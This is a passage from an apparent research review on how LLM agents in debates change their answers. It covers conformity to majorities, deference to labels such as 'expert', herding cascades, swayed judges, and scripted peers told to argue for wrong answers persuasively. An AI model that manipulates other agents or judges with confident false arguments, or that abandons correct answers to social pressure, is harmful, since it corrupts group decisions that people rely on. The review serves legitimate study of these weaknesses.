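Comparing the three responses shows what changed the agent's answer. Hao and colleagues classed a case as instability if the agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone, and as strict conformity if it kept its answer alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the answers. A case corresponds to persuasion if the agent kept its answer in both of those conditions and switched to a peer's answer only after reading the reasons.

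| Type of case | Number | Share of all cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Persuasion | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% | – | – | – |
| No change | 1,687 | 32.4% | – | – | – |

Instability was twice as common as conformity and four times as common as persuasion. Persuasion changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so reading reasons did not guarantee improvement.

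After seeing their peers' answers, the agents changed 2,436 of their 5,200 answers, or 47%. In more than half of these cases, the agent had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Only 960 of the changes, or 39%, met the definition of conformity, so counting every change as conformity would have overstated it by a factor of 2.5.

BenchForm has this weakness because it compares one answer given alone with one given after the peers have spoken. Wynn and colleagues' count of right answers that became wrong has it too, although their comparison of group accuracy before and after debate doesn't depend on why the agents changed their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment controls for it better because it included agents that revised alone. Instability probably explains little of Soffer and colleagues' result. Random changes should scatter across all the wrong options, but only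 4.4% of their models' answers were neither the right one nor the majority's.

Subtracting the share of answers a model changes without peers from the share it changes after seeing peers' answers is an unreliable way to measure conformity. On the same exam questions, Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone but only 48% when it saw its peers' answers, so subtraction would give a negative value for conformity. Yet Qwen3-Plus switched to a peer's answer for about 39% of the answers it had kept when alone. That rate was 29% for GPT-4o and about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which changed only 12% of its answers without peers.

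The shares are less exact than the definitions suggest. An agent that kept its answer once when alone might have changed it on another try, so some of the apparent conformity may be chance. On a different set of science questions, two identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers 22% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The error could also run the other way, because an agent that changed its answer alone counts as unstable even if its peers' reasons would have persuaded it anyway.

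The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers. When they asked it to "reconsider", it changed 16.7%. A debate prompt that invites agents to reconsider will therefore produce some changed answers even without peer influence.

Reading one another's answers and reasons made the copies individually more accurate but did not improve their majority vote. On the questions where the copies had disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after the exchange. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

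### Whether majorities mislead more than they correct

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that following the majority causes more mistakes than it corrects. They tested four small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six scripted peers without any reasons, and answered again.

Qu and colleagues found that six peers who agreed with each other influenced agents more when the peers were wrong than when they were right. When the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the share of right answers that agents changed to wrong ones was 62.9%, up 47 points from 15.6% with a split group. When the peers agreed on the right answer, the share of wrong answers that agents changed to right ones was 51.5%, up 19 points from 32.7% with a split group.

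The baseline makes this difference look larger than it is. In the split group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had a clear lead. Making the peers unanimously right added only three votes to that lead, while making them unanimously wrong removed all support for the right answer and put six votes behind a single wrong one. Compared directly, the two unanimous groups differ by 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%). Part of this gap probably reflects difficulty, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, because questions that a model first got wrong tend to be harder.

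The averages also combine very different models. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its right answers and corrected only 5.0% of its wrong ones. Mistral and Llama were in between, and both were easier to mislead than to correct.

Hao and colleagues found instead that GPT-4o agents were easier to correct than to mislead, after allowing for the number of peers who shared an agent's first answer. Agents that saw only answers gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one in 24.4% of cases. When an agent was wrong and at least one peer was right, it adopted the right answer in 33.1% of cases. In El and colleagues' simulated communities, neighbours with right answers also had slightly more influence than neighbours with wrong ones. The evidence therefore doesn't support a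 general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

The number of correct peers matters much more. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and varied the answers of four scripted peers. The model reached the right answer 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one correct peer against a wrong majority of three, 61.2% with two correct peers, and 89.2% with three.

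In ordinary groups, agents that needed correcting rarely had peers who were mostly right. Of the wrong answers that GPT-4o kept when it reconsidered alone, 49% came from agents with no correct peer, and 11% came from agents whose peers were mostly right. Following the majority will therefore often fail to correct an agent's wrong answer.

Conformity can also harm a group without making any single agent less accurate. When Qu and colleagues' scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models changed 56.8% of their own wrong first answers to that one, compared with 20.7% when the peers were split. These agents were wrong both before and after switching. But a minority of right answers can win a vote when the wrong answers are scattered over several options, and will probably lose once the wrong answers converge on one.

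### Experts, team leaders and other labels

A sensible agent would give more weight to reliable peers. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models respond to only a description of their peers. They gave yes-or-no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The prompt said that a group of human experts, friends or other language models had all given the same answer, which was correct half the time.

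The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as a group of nine. The last column shows how often the four models were wrong when the prompt mentioned no group. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Nine experts, wrong | Nine language models, wrong | Model's own error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 36.5 | 16.0 | 10–12 |
| StrategyQA (several facts) | 39.0 | 15.5 | 4–11 |
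| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 63.9 | 38.7 | 13–38 |

The last column matters because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that makes a mistake by itself matches a wrong group's answer even if the group had no influence. On reading comprehension, nine other language models added only about five points to the error rate, while nine experts added about 25. Friends had about as much influence as language models, which suggests that the word "expert" mattered more than the word "human".

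Bajaj and Tiganj also gave models conflicting answers from one human expert and one language model. The tested models usually kept the answer they had given on their own, changing it in about 7% of cases on the two factual tests and 13% on moral judgements. When they changed it, they switched to the expert's answer 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the test.

Deferring to an expert is reasonable if the expertise is real. But an agent's "expert reviewer" label may be only a line that a developer wrote in a prompt, and the agent can run on the same model as the others. Models respond even to labels with less meaning. When Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue", it adopted a wrong answer in 16.4% of trials with blue peers and 4.2% with green peers. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, the difference was larger among people, who conformed 58% of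 the time with their own group and 8% with another.

A claim about safety had a similar effect. Models followed a wrong majority in 19.6% of trials when Soffer and colleagues described it as having passed safety training or an audit, and in 6.2% when they described it as lacking this credential. The rate differed even though neither description included information about the peers' skill at the task.

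Group labels can even make a correct dissenter increase conformity. When most peers belonged to the model's own group and were wrong, a single correct peer from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. These group effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

When Qu and colleagues gave one member of the split group a job title such as "team leader", the share of right answers that became wrong rose from 15.6% to 20.6%. When they increased the number of leaders from one to five, the models became about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the leaders' answer, whether or not it was right. But in this test the leaders all gave one answer and the remaining peers gave another, so each additional leader also added a vote for the leaders' answer. The increase could therefore be due to the titles, the additional votes, or both.

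### Songs, crowds and runaway cascades

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the peers' answers. When agents influence each other instead, an early preference can reinforce itself. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs by unknown bands.

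Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and showed the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a short profile with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. One at a time, each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and said which of the four it would recommend.

The researchers ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models, and all the agents in a world used the same model. In one world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the songs in random order. In another eight, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

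A song has no correct rating, so Hashemi and colleagues used its popularity in the world without counts as a measure of its appeal to that model. They then calculated how far each of the other worlds departed from it:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in a world with counts and qᵢ is its share in the world without them. If the shares are the same, D is 0. With natural logarithms, a song that rises from a 2% share to 20% contributes 0.20 × log 10, or 0.46.

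Every model departed significantly from its independent choices once the agents could see the counts. On average, D was about nine times as large as in the human experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when they were sorted by popularity. In the sorted lists, GPT-5's D was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability departed less.

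The outcome also depended on chance events at the start. When songs were sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for all 13 models. Separate worlds running the same model could therefore end up with different favourites. Among models without step-by-step reasoning, the differences between worlds were more than twice as large as among people. With sorted lists, the differences were slightly smaller for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people.

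To see whether the cascades corrected themselves, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the independent ranking. In the human data, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs appeared in random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 when popular songs came first. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The models' cascades generally did not correct themselves within 720 turns, though they might have over a longer run.

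The comparison with people is rough because people in Music Lab listened to recordings and decided which to download, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. People were also drawn to songs near the top of a list regardless of where those songs came from, but most models were not. Some of the human herding in the sorted lists may have come from the layout. If so, the true difference between people and models is larger than it appears.

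The song experiment is also more relevant to rankings and recommendations than to questions with a right answer, because its agents saw counts but exchanged no reasons, and had no evidence that could prove a popular choice wrong. El and colleagues' communities did exchange reasons, and more of them moved towards the right answer to a maths problem than away from it. But a system that shows agents only a running tally, such as the number of reviewers who have approved a document, is more like the song experiment than a debate.

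### Graders who see what the peers said

The same influence can also affect the model that grades the answers. Multiple-choice tests have an answer key, but developers often use another language model to judge open-ended answers. If this judge also reads the discussion, its ratings could change because the answers changed or because the discussion swayed it.

Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated these effects in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. They used the same four small models as *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, but asked for answers of one to three sentences. Each agent answered a question, read statements from six invented people, and answered again. Those four models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini acted as judges and rated each revised answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six statements and once with them.

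The statements changed the agent's answers. Guerra and colleagues used a separate program to estimate how strongly each answer supported a false claim. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, average support for the claim was 14.2% when the agent simply answered again. It rose to 32.6% when all six people made the false claim and fell to 9.0% when all six were right.

The statements also changed the ratings of identical answers, but the direction depended on the judge. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when it saw that the six people were right, and lower when it saw that they were wrong. Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen showed almost no such pattern. These shifts show that the effect of peer pressure a researcher finds could depend on which judge they use and whether it has read the discussion. They don't show that any judge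 was conforming, because Guerra and colleagues did not measure whether each answer agreed with the six people.

Hiding the discussion removes this influence but doesn't make the judge reliable. The four small judges rated correct answers 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time without an answer key, compared with 97.5% of the time with one. An orchestrator picking the best answer after a debate also has no answer key, and it has usually read the whole discussion.

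## How far one confident or persuasive agent moves the others

A single peer can sway an agent only through its message, whereas a majority can do so by its size alone. Suppose an agent that favours A receives this message from a peer: "It's definitely B. I'm 95% sure, because the contract was signed before the law changed." The message combines a number, a confident tone and an argument, and its effect also depends on how likely the agent already thought B was. Any of these could explain a switch to B. A developer could correct the number, tell agents to write plainly or withhold the argument, but each fix works only if it targets what caused the switch.

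### An emphatic falsehood against a calm truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) set a confident agent against a calm one on questions from TruthfulQA. The calm agent received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. The confident agent received a false answer and defended it forcefully and emotionally, admitting no doubt. A judge running on the same model read both arguments in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The five models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, Granite, Phi and Qwen families.

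To measure how strongly a judge believed the false answers it chose, Agarwal and Khanna defined a confidence-weighted persuasion override rate:

CW-POR = (sum of cᵢ over the questions where the judge chose the false answer) / (sum of cᵢ over all questions).

Here cᵢ is the judge's confidence on question i. It equals the stated rating divided by 5, multiplied by the token probability of the chosen answer. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

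A judge that chooses the false answer on three questions out of ten has a confidence-weighted error rate of 2.7/6.2, or 44%, if its confidence c is 0.9 on those three and 0.5 on the other seven. Swapping the two values, so that the judge is more confident when it is right, lowers the rate to 1.5/7.8, or 19%.

Agarwal and Khanna found that even the smaller models could write false arguments that their judges accepted, often with high confidence. Phi-4, one of the largest models, stayed fairly confident when it chose wrongly. The weighted rate also varied with the word limit, which was the same for both agents and ranged from 30 to 300 words. Most judges did best at 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, the rate rose again for Mistral but stayed fairly low for Phi-4.

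This is weak evidence about tone, because the false answer was always emphatic and the true one always calm. The false answers were also common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. A judge that already held such a belief would have chosen the false answer in any tone, and Agarwal and Khanna did not compare the judge's choices with what it would have answered alone.

### Answers the listener already half believed

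Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured how much a model's initial preference affects whether it changes its answer after hearing another agent's. They recorded the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to each option of a multiple-choice question. They then told it which option another agent had chosen, without giving any reasons, and let it answer again. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

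| Answer given by the peer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | OpinionQA (survey questions) | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's first choice | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Listener's second choice | 51 | 58 | 9 | 61 | 48 |
| Listener's least likely choice | 25 | 37 | 4 | 52 | 29 |

GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-4.1 also switched to their second choice more often than to their least likely one. The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of questions, 62% of which came from MMLU-Pro. The model rarely changed its answer on the much easier school science questions.

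Cho and colleagues use "perceived confidence" to mean the probability that the listener assigns to the peer's answer. The name is misleading, because the peer stated no confidence and its messages differed only in the option they named. The researchers report that listeners changed their answers most often when their confidence in their own answer was low and their "perceived confidence" in the peer was high. This describes a listener undecided between two answers rather than one deferring to a confident peer.

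It can be sensible for a model to switch more readily to its second choice than to a less likely option. Suppose a listener gives four options 50%, 35%, 10% and 5%, and knows that its peer is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks each wrong option equally often. If the peer names the listener's second choice, the listener should use Bayes' rule to raise that option from 35% to 71%, and switch. The least likely option would rise from 5% to 19% if the peer named it, so the listener should keep its original answer. The 29% flip rate for the least likely answer is therefore harder to justify than the 48% for the second choice. Still, hearing the second choice lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge.

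The peer's credentials mattered less. When the peer named the listener's second choice, the listener changed its answer 51% of the time if the peer had a graduate degree and 46% if it had a high school diploma. An employer had slightly more influence than an employee (54% versus 52%). Expertise in the question's subject made a larger difference on the 198 GPQA questions, where listeners changed 72% of their answers for experts in the right field and 46% for experts in other fields.

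An agent's stated confidence poorly predicts how easily other agents can change its answer. Hao and colleagues ran an experiment with copies of GPT-4o that separated conformity from other causes of changed answers. Agents that conformed had stated an average confidence of 96.7% in their first answers, compared with 97.4% for agents that kept their answers throughout.

### Stubborn and too easily swayed

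Agents in a debate have usually given an answer before they hear from the others. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how a model's earlier answer affects its response to advice. They could hide that answer from the model by replacing it with "xx", because a language model without a separate memory, unlike a person, has access to its earlier answer only if the prompt contains it.

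In one study, the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a city. It then received advice from a fictional second language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a percentage.

When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, measured by token probabilities, by about 21 percentage points, even though it received no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, so having an answer in the prompt was not enough to produce it.

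Disagreement also moved Gemma's confidence too far. When its answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. When its answer was visible, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.0 times as far, after adjusting for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

These two biases can have opposite effects. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's odds should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, a drop of 17 points. If the average figures apply, the drop is 2.6 times as large when the model can't see its earlier answer, which leaves it at 36% and makes it switch. When it can see that answer, the drop is 34 points, but the boost adds back 21, so the model ends at 67% and keeps its answer. The same model can therefore seem to respond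 too much or too little to disagreement, depending on whether its prompt includes its earlier answer.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because outsiders can't access its probabilities.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, also found that models favour text labelled as their own. They took debates among copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B and swapped the labels on an agent's earlier response and a peer's, leaving the wording unchanged. An agent's odds of choosing one answer over the other were 2.1 to 3.7 times as high, depending on the model, when the response giving that answer was labelled as the agent's own.

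Authorship can matter less when the prompt contains only one worked solution. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, showed Qwen3.5-27B its own correct solution before a note that named a wrong answer. The solution removed most of the note's effect, whether Ni attributed it to the model or to another participant. Replaying the model's wrong first answer in the same way also made that answer harder to correct, reducing the share of errors that a correct note could fix from 80% to 23%.

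### What an argument adds

Ni also measured what a false argument adds to a bare claim. He took 300 four-option questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts and added a note naming the most tempting wrong option for that model. Without a note, the model was wrong on about 1% of the questions. A bare note after the options raised the error rate to 21.7%, and the same note followed by a false argument raised it to 40.4%. When the note and argument came before the question instead, the error rate reached 67.2%. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, wrote the arguments to be as persuasive as possible, so ordinary mistakes may be less convincing.

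Much of the influence in ordinary debates also comes from arguments. Batra and colleagues removed either the reasoning or the final answer line from peers' messages. With Qwen3.5-9B, the answers alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the listener's by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because reasoning usually reveals which answer it supports even without the final line.

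Listeners often seem to settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning. When Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen agents that were about to change their answers after reading peers and made them answer at once, 65% already gave the answer they later settled on. The figure was 22% among agents that changed their answers without reading peers. An agent's written explanation may therefore justify a decision it has already made, so readers can't rely on it to learn why the agent switched.

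A conclusion can also spread without supporting reasons. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, as agents that received a draft answer along with evidence of their own, such as retrieved passages. The models were right without the draft in 2,667 cases, but wrong with it in 297 of those, or 11%. This rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and test. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined, the model had copied the draft's wrong answer.

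Gong and colleagues then changed only the draft's final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion. This had a significant effect in four of the nine combinations of model and test. So a conclusion can sometimes sway an agent even when the reasoning before it supports a different answer.

### Stronger, longer and more rhetorical peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one representative agent reads the answers and reasons of five peers and makes the final decision. They secretly told some peers to choose a wrong answer and argue plausibly for it, and they varied several features of the argument. They tested Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on exam questions, choices between software tools and questions designed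 to expose social stereotypes.

Most representatives stayed accurate with one or two misleading peers, but accuracy fell sharply once there were three. Gemma's accuracy fell below 10% when all five peers were misleading.

Ko and colleagues varied what they call perceived expertise by running the misleading peers on different models. A 7B representative did worse when 14B peers replaced 7B ones, and a 14B representative did better when its peers were weaker. The prompts did not announce any peer's ability, so this influence must have come through the messages themselves. The result is therefore better evidence that well-made arguments persuade agents than that agents defer to experts. The peers' influence also depended on more than their general ability. In several tasks, the Qwen representatives lost more accuracy when the peers ran on Qwen2.5 14B than when they ran on GPT-4o, perhaps because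 text from a related model was more convincing to them.

Ko and colleagues also varied the length of a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. Longer arguments lowered accuracy on most tasks. On the stereotype questions, the 7B representative lost three to four points. The 14B representative lost about ten points when the text supplied the answer, but almost none when the text was ambiguous. Agarwal and Khanna found no such steady decline, possibly because in their experiment the true answer grew longer too. Longer arguments can also contain more reasons, so neither experiment shows that agents respond to length itself.

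The effect of persuasive style depended on the model and the type of question. Three misleading peers who stressed their credentials, used formal logic or appealed to emotion misled the 7B representative no more than peers with neutral arguments did, and sometimes less. The 14B representative lost accuracy on exam questions when peers stressed their credentials or used formal logic. On ambiguous stereotype questions, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to seven points, but they had no effect when the text supplied the answer.

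### Tone with the argument held fixed

Ni tested tone more cleanly by wording the same note either as a flat statement that the answer was B or as a guess, from someone who wasn't sure, that it was probably B. The assertive version raised Qwen3.5-27B's error rate by 16 percentage points when the note stood alone and by 27 when a false argument followed.

Some response to tone is reasonable, because a writer who admits doubt should have less influence. But the model had answered these questions correctly in every screening attempt, and the assertive note gave it no further evidence.

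Models can agree more with users who sound less confident. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared questions ending in "right?" with questions ending in "maybe?" across 106 models. The "maybe?" version drew more agreement in 103 of them, and the average difference across all the models was 27 points. One explanation is that a model can read "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" as asking whether Luna might be better, and can say yes to that about either option. By contrast, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that models agreed more with users who expressed stronger commitment to a claim, especially when users phrased it as a command. Together, these results suggest that the effect of confident wording depends on the form of the sentence, but neither shows how a model treats a factual claim from another agent.

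Hedging can also put an agent at a disadvantage when a judge compares answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases about certainty, and more so when the phrases expressed doubt. An agent that admits uncertainty may therefore lose to one that is just as unsure but doesn't say so.

### The advantage of speaking last

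An agent may also seem persuasive because of when it speaks. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in groups of three a false passage relevant to the question. No agent was told to deceive the others. The groups ran on Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B, and answered questions about common sense, morality and facts. The agents spoke in the same order every turn, and the researchers chose at random which positions received the passage.

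With one misinformed agent, the other two moved towards its answer more often than towards each other's because it disagreed more. In the first turn, it disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and task, while the uninformed agents disagreed with each other in 7% to 39%. When agents disagreed, they adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than an uninformed peer's. From the first turn to the second, they usually adopted it less often, partly because an uninformed peer that disagreed tended to be right.

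Suppose agents adopt 20% of the dissenting answers they read, whoever gives them. An agent that dissents in 80 of 100 cases has its answer adopted in 16, and one that dissents in 20 has its answer adopted in four. The first agent looks four times as influential, although each of its messages is no more persuasive.

Agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer far more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%). Under the rule that Becker and colleagues call consensus, the last speaker's final answer also becomes the group's. When one agent was misinformed, voting beat this rule on moral questions with all three models, mainly because of debates in which that agent spoke last. A developer can avoid this harm by counting votes or changing who speaks last, without making any agent less persuasive.

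The last position is not always the strongest. In Ni's experiment, a bare claim did the most harm when it came just before the model answered, but a claim with an argument did the most harm when it came before the question. Cho and colleagues found that agents changed their answers more often when the prompt listed disagreeing peers before agreeing ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed peers from highest to lowest stated confidence and found that agents followed the most common answer more than the first one. Wu and colleagues found that letting agents choose the order in which they discussed the characters in a logic puzzle had no significant effect on accuracy.

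These experiments varied different things, including the order of speakers, answers in a prompt and topics, so their results need not match. Still, they show that researchers should randomise the order before concluding that one agent is more persuasive than another.

### A number without the rest

Kumaran and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a stated number, because they varied the adviser's stated accuracy and kept the rest of the message the same. On a question with two options, a listener should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the listener is. Gemma switched far too readily when its own answer was hidden.

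| Adviser's stated accuracy | Listener's confidence below which it should switch | Listener's confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Unless its own confidence was above 77%, Gemma usually followed an adviser with 50% accuracy, even though the prompt included a reminder that such an adviser is no better than a coin toss. Gemma switched much more often when the adviser's accuracy was higher. But the accuracy figure described the adviser's past record over many questions, not how sure the adviser was of this answer.

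Batra and colleagues described a peer's track record to the listening model in words. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the listener would favor the peer's answer over its own by 1.8 with Qwen, 2.4 with Llama and 6.7 with Gemma. Changing the peer's status from an ordinary member of the public to a professor multiplied those odds by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

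The confidence scores that debating agents show each other have had much smaller effects. They made no significant difference to accuracy or agreement in Wu and colleagues' puzzles. Even perfect scores helped only a little in Yoffe and colleagues' experiments. Lin and Hooi reported consistent gains, but only with a prompt that drew attention to the scores. Zhu and colleagues had to train their agents to use the scores.

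None of these experiments kept a peer's answer and argument fixed while changing only its stated confidence, say from 60% to 95%. There is stronger evidence that agents respond to arguments and move more easily towards answers they already found plausible. A confident tone has a clear effect in Ni's test, but that test covers only one model. Ordinary debates can't show the effect of stated confidence when nearly all agents state the same number, as they did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's, because most listeners then have no difference in confidence to respond to.

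## Whether calibrated agents make a calibrated group

A group's confidence can be badly wrong even when every agent in it is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task, though two agents could equally do one step each. Each step succeeds half the time and is reported with 50% confidence, and the task succeeds only if both steps do. Multiplying the reported confidences gives the task a 25% chance of success. But with the same reports, the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

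When agents tend to fail together, a chain of their findings can be more reliable than multiplying their probabilities suggests. Three findings that each have an 80% chance of being right would all be right 51% of the time if they were independent, but 80% of the time if they were always right or wrong together. When agents answer the same question, however, shared failures make their agreement weaker evidence, because one agent may have copied the other, or both may run on the same base model and share its misconception.

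### Averaging probabilities and adding log-odds

The two classical ways to pool probabilities are to average them and to add their log-odds. Suppose two agents both answer yes to a yes-or-no question, each with a calibrated confidence of 80%. The average is 80%. Each agent's log-odds are 1.39, so the sum is 2.77, which is a probability of 94%.

The higher figure is correct if the agents err independently. On 100 such questions, both are right on 64 and both are wrong on 4, so their shared answer is right in 64 of 68 cases. If the second agent only repeats the first one's evidence, the sum counts that evidence twice. Halving the sum, which averages the two log-odds, gives 1.39, or 80% again. Averaging therefore suits agents that repeat each other and adding suits independent ones, but most groups fall between these two cases.

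If one agent says yes at 90% and the other says no at 70%, the second gives yes a probability of 30%, so the average is 60%. Subtracting the log-odds gives 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, or about 79% for yes. Counting cases gives the same result. Independent agents with these confidences disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the more confident one is right on 27 of those 34.

Extra answer options can make agreement stronger evidence than these formulas imply, because two wrong agents may choose different wrong answers. If the two 80% agents face four options and spread their mistakes evenly, an answer they share is right 98% of the time. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the two agents' shared answer would be right about 95% of the time, close to the figure for two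 options.

### What agreement is worth

Researchers often express shared mistakes as an effective number of independent agents. For k agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

This equals k when the correlation ρ is 0, and it falls to 1 when ρ is 1. As the group grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so adding more agents with the same habits soon barely increases it.

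Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model separately judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

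The effective number fits this result well. Each model was right about 68% of the time. If two independent judges with that accuracy split their mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels, an answer they share is right 90% of the time. Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed.

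Models with no contact can share mistakes even when their answers look varied. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates. A model's answers to one question scatter independently around a typical value, which is often wrong. Averaging 30 answers from one model removes the scatter but not the error. Using different models helps only a little, because their errors correlate at 0.59, which makes 30 answers from different models worth 1.65 independent ones.

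### Combining two agents' confidence, step by step

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, built a procedure that measures and corrects for this overlap. Two agents answer a question separately, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Each answer comes with a confidence score, either the agent's own rating from 0 to 10 or a figure computed from its token probabilities. The procedure then takes four steps.

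1. It recalibrates the scores on questions with known answers. A raw score p becomes 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + d, and the program fits a, b and d to the agent's record.
2. It decides whether to accept each agent's revised answer. It does so only if the agent's log-odds rose by more than a threshold learned for that agent. A rise from 70% to 80% adds 0.54, so it passes a threshold of 0.4 but not one of 0.6. Otherwise the first answer and its confidence stand.
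3. It combines the two remaining answers. If they match, it adds their log-odds. If they differ, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger.
4. It multiplies the result by a discount w between 0 and 1, also fitted to questions with known answers. A discount of 1 treats the agents as independent, and 0.5 treats two equally confident agents that agree as one.

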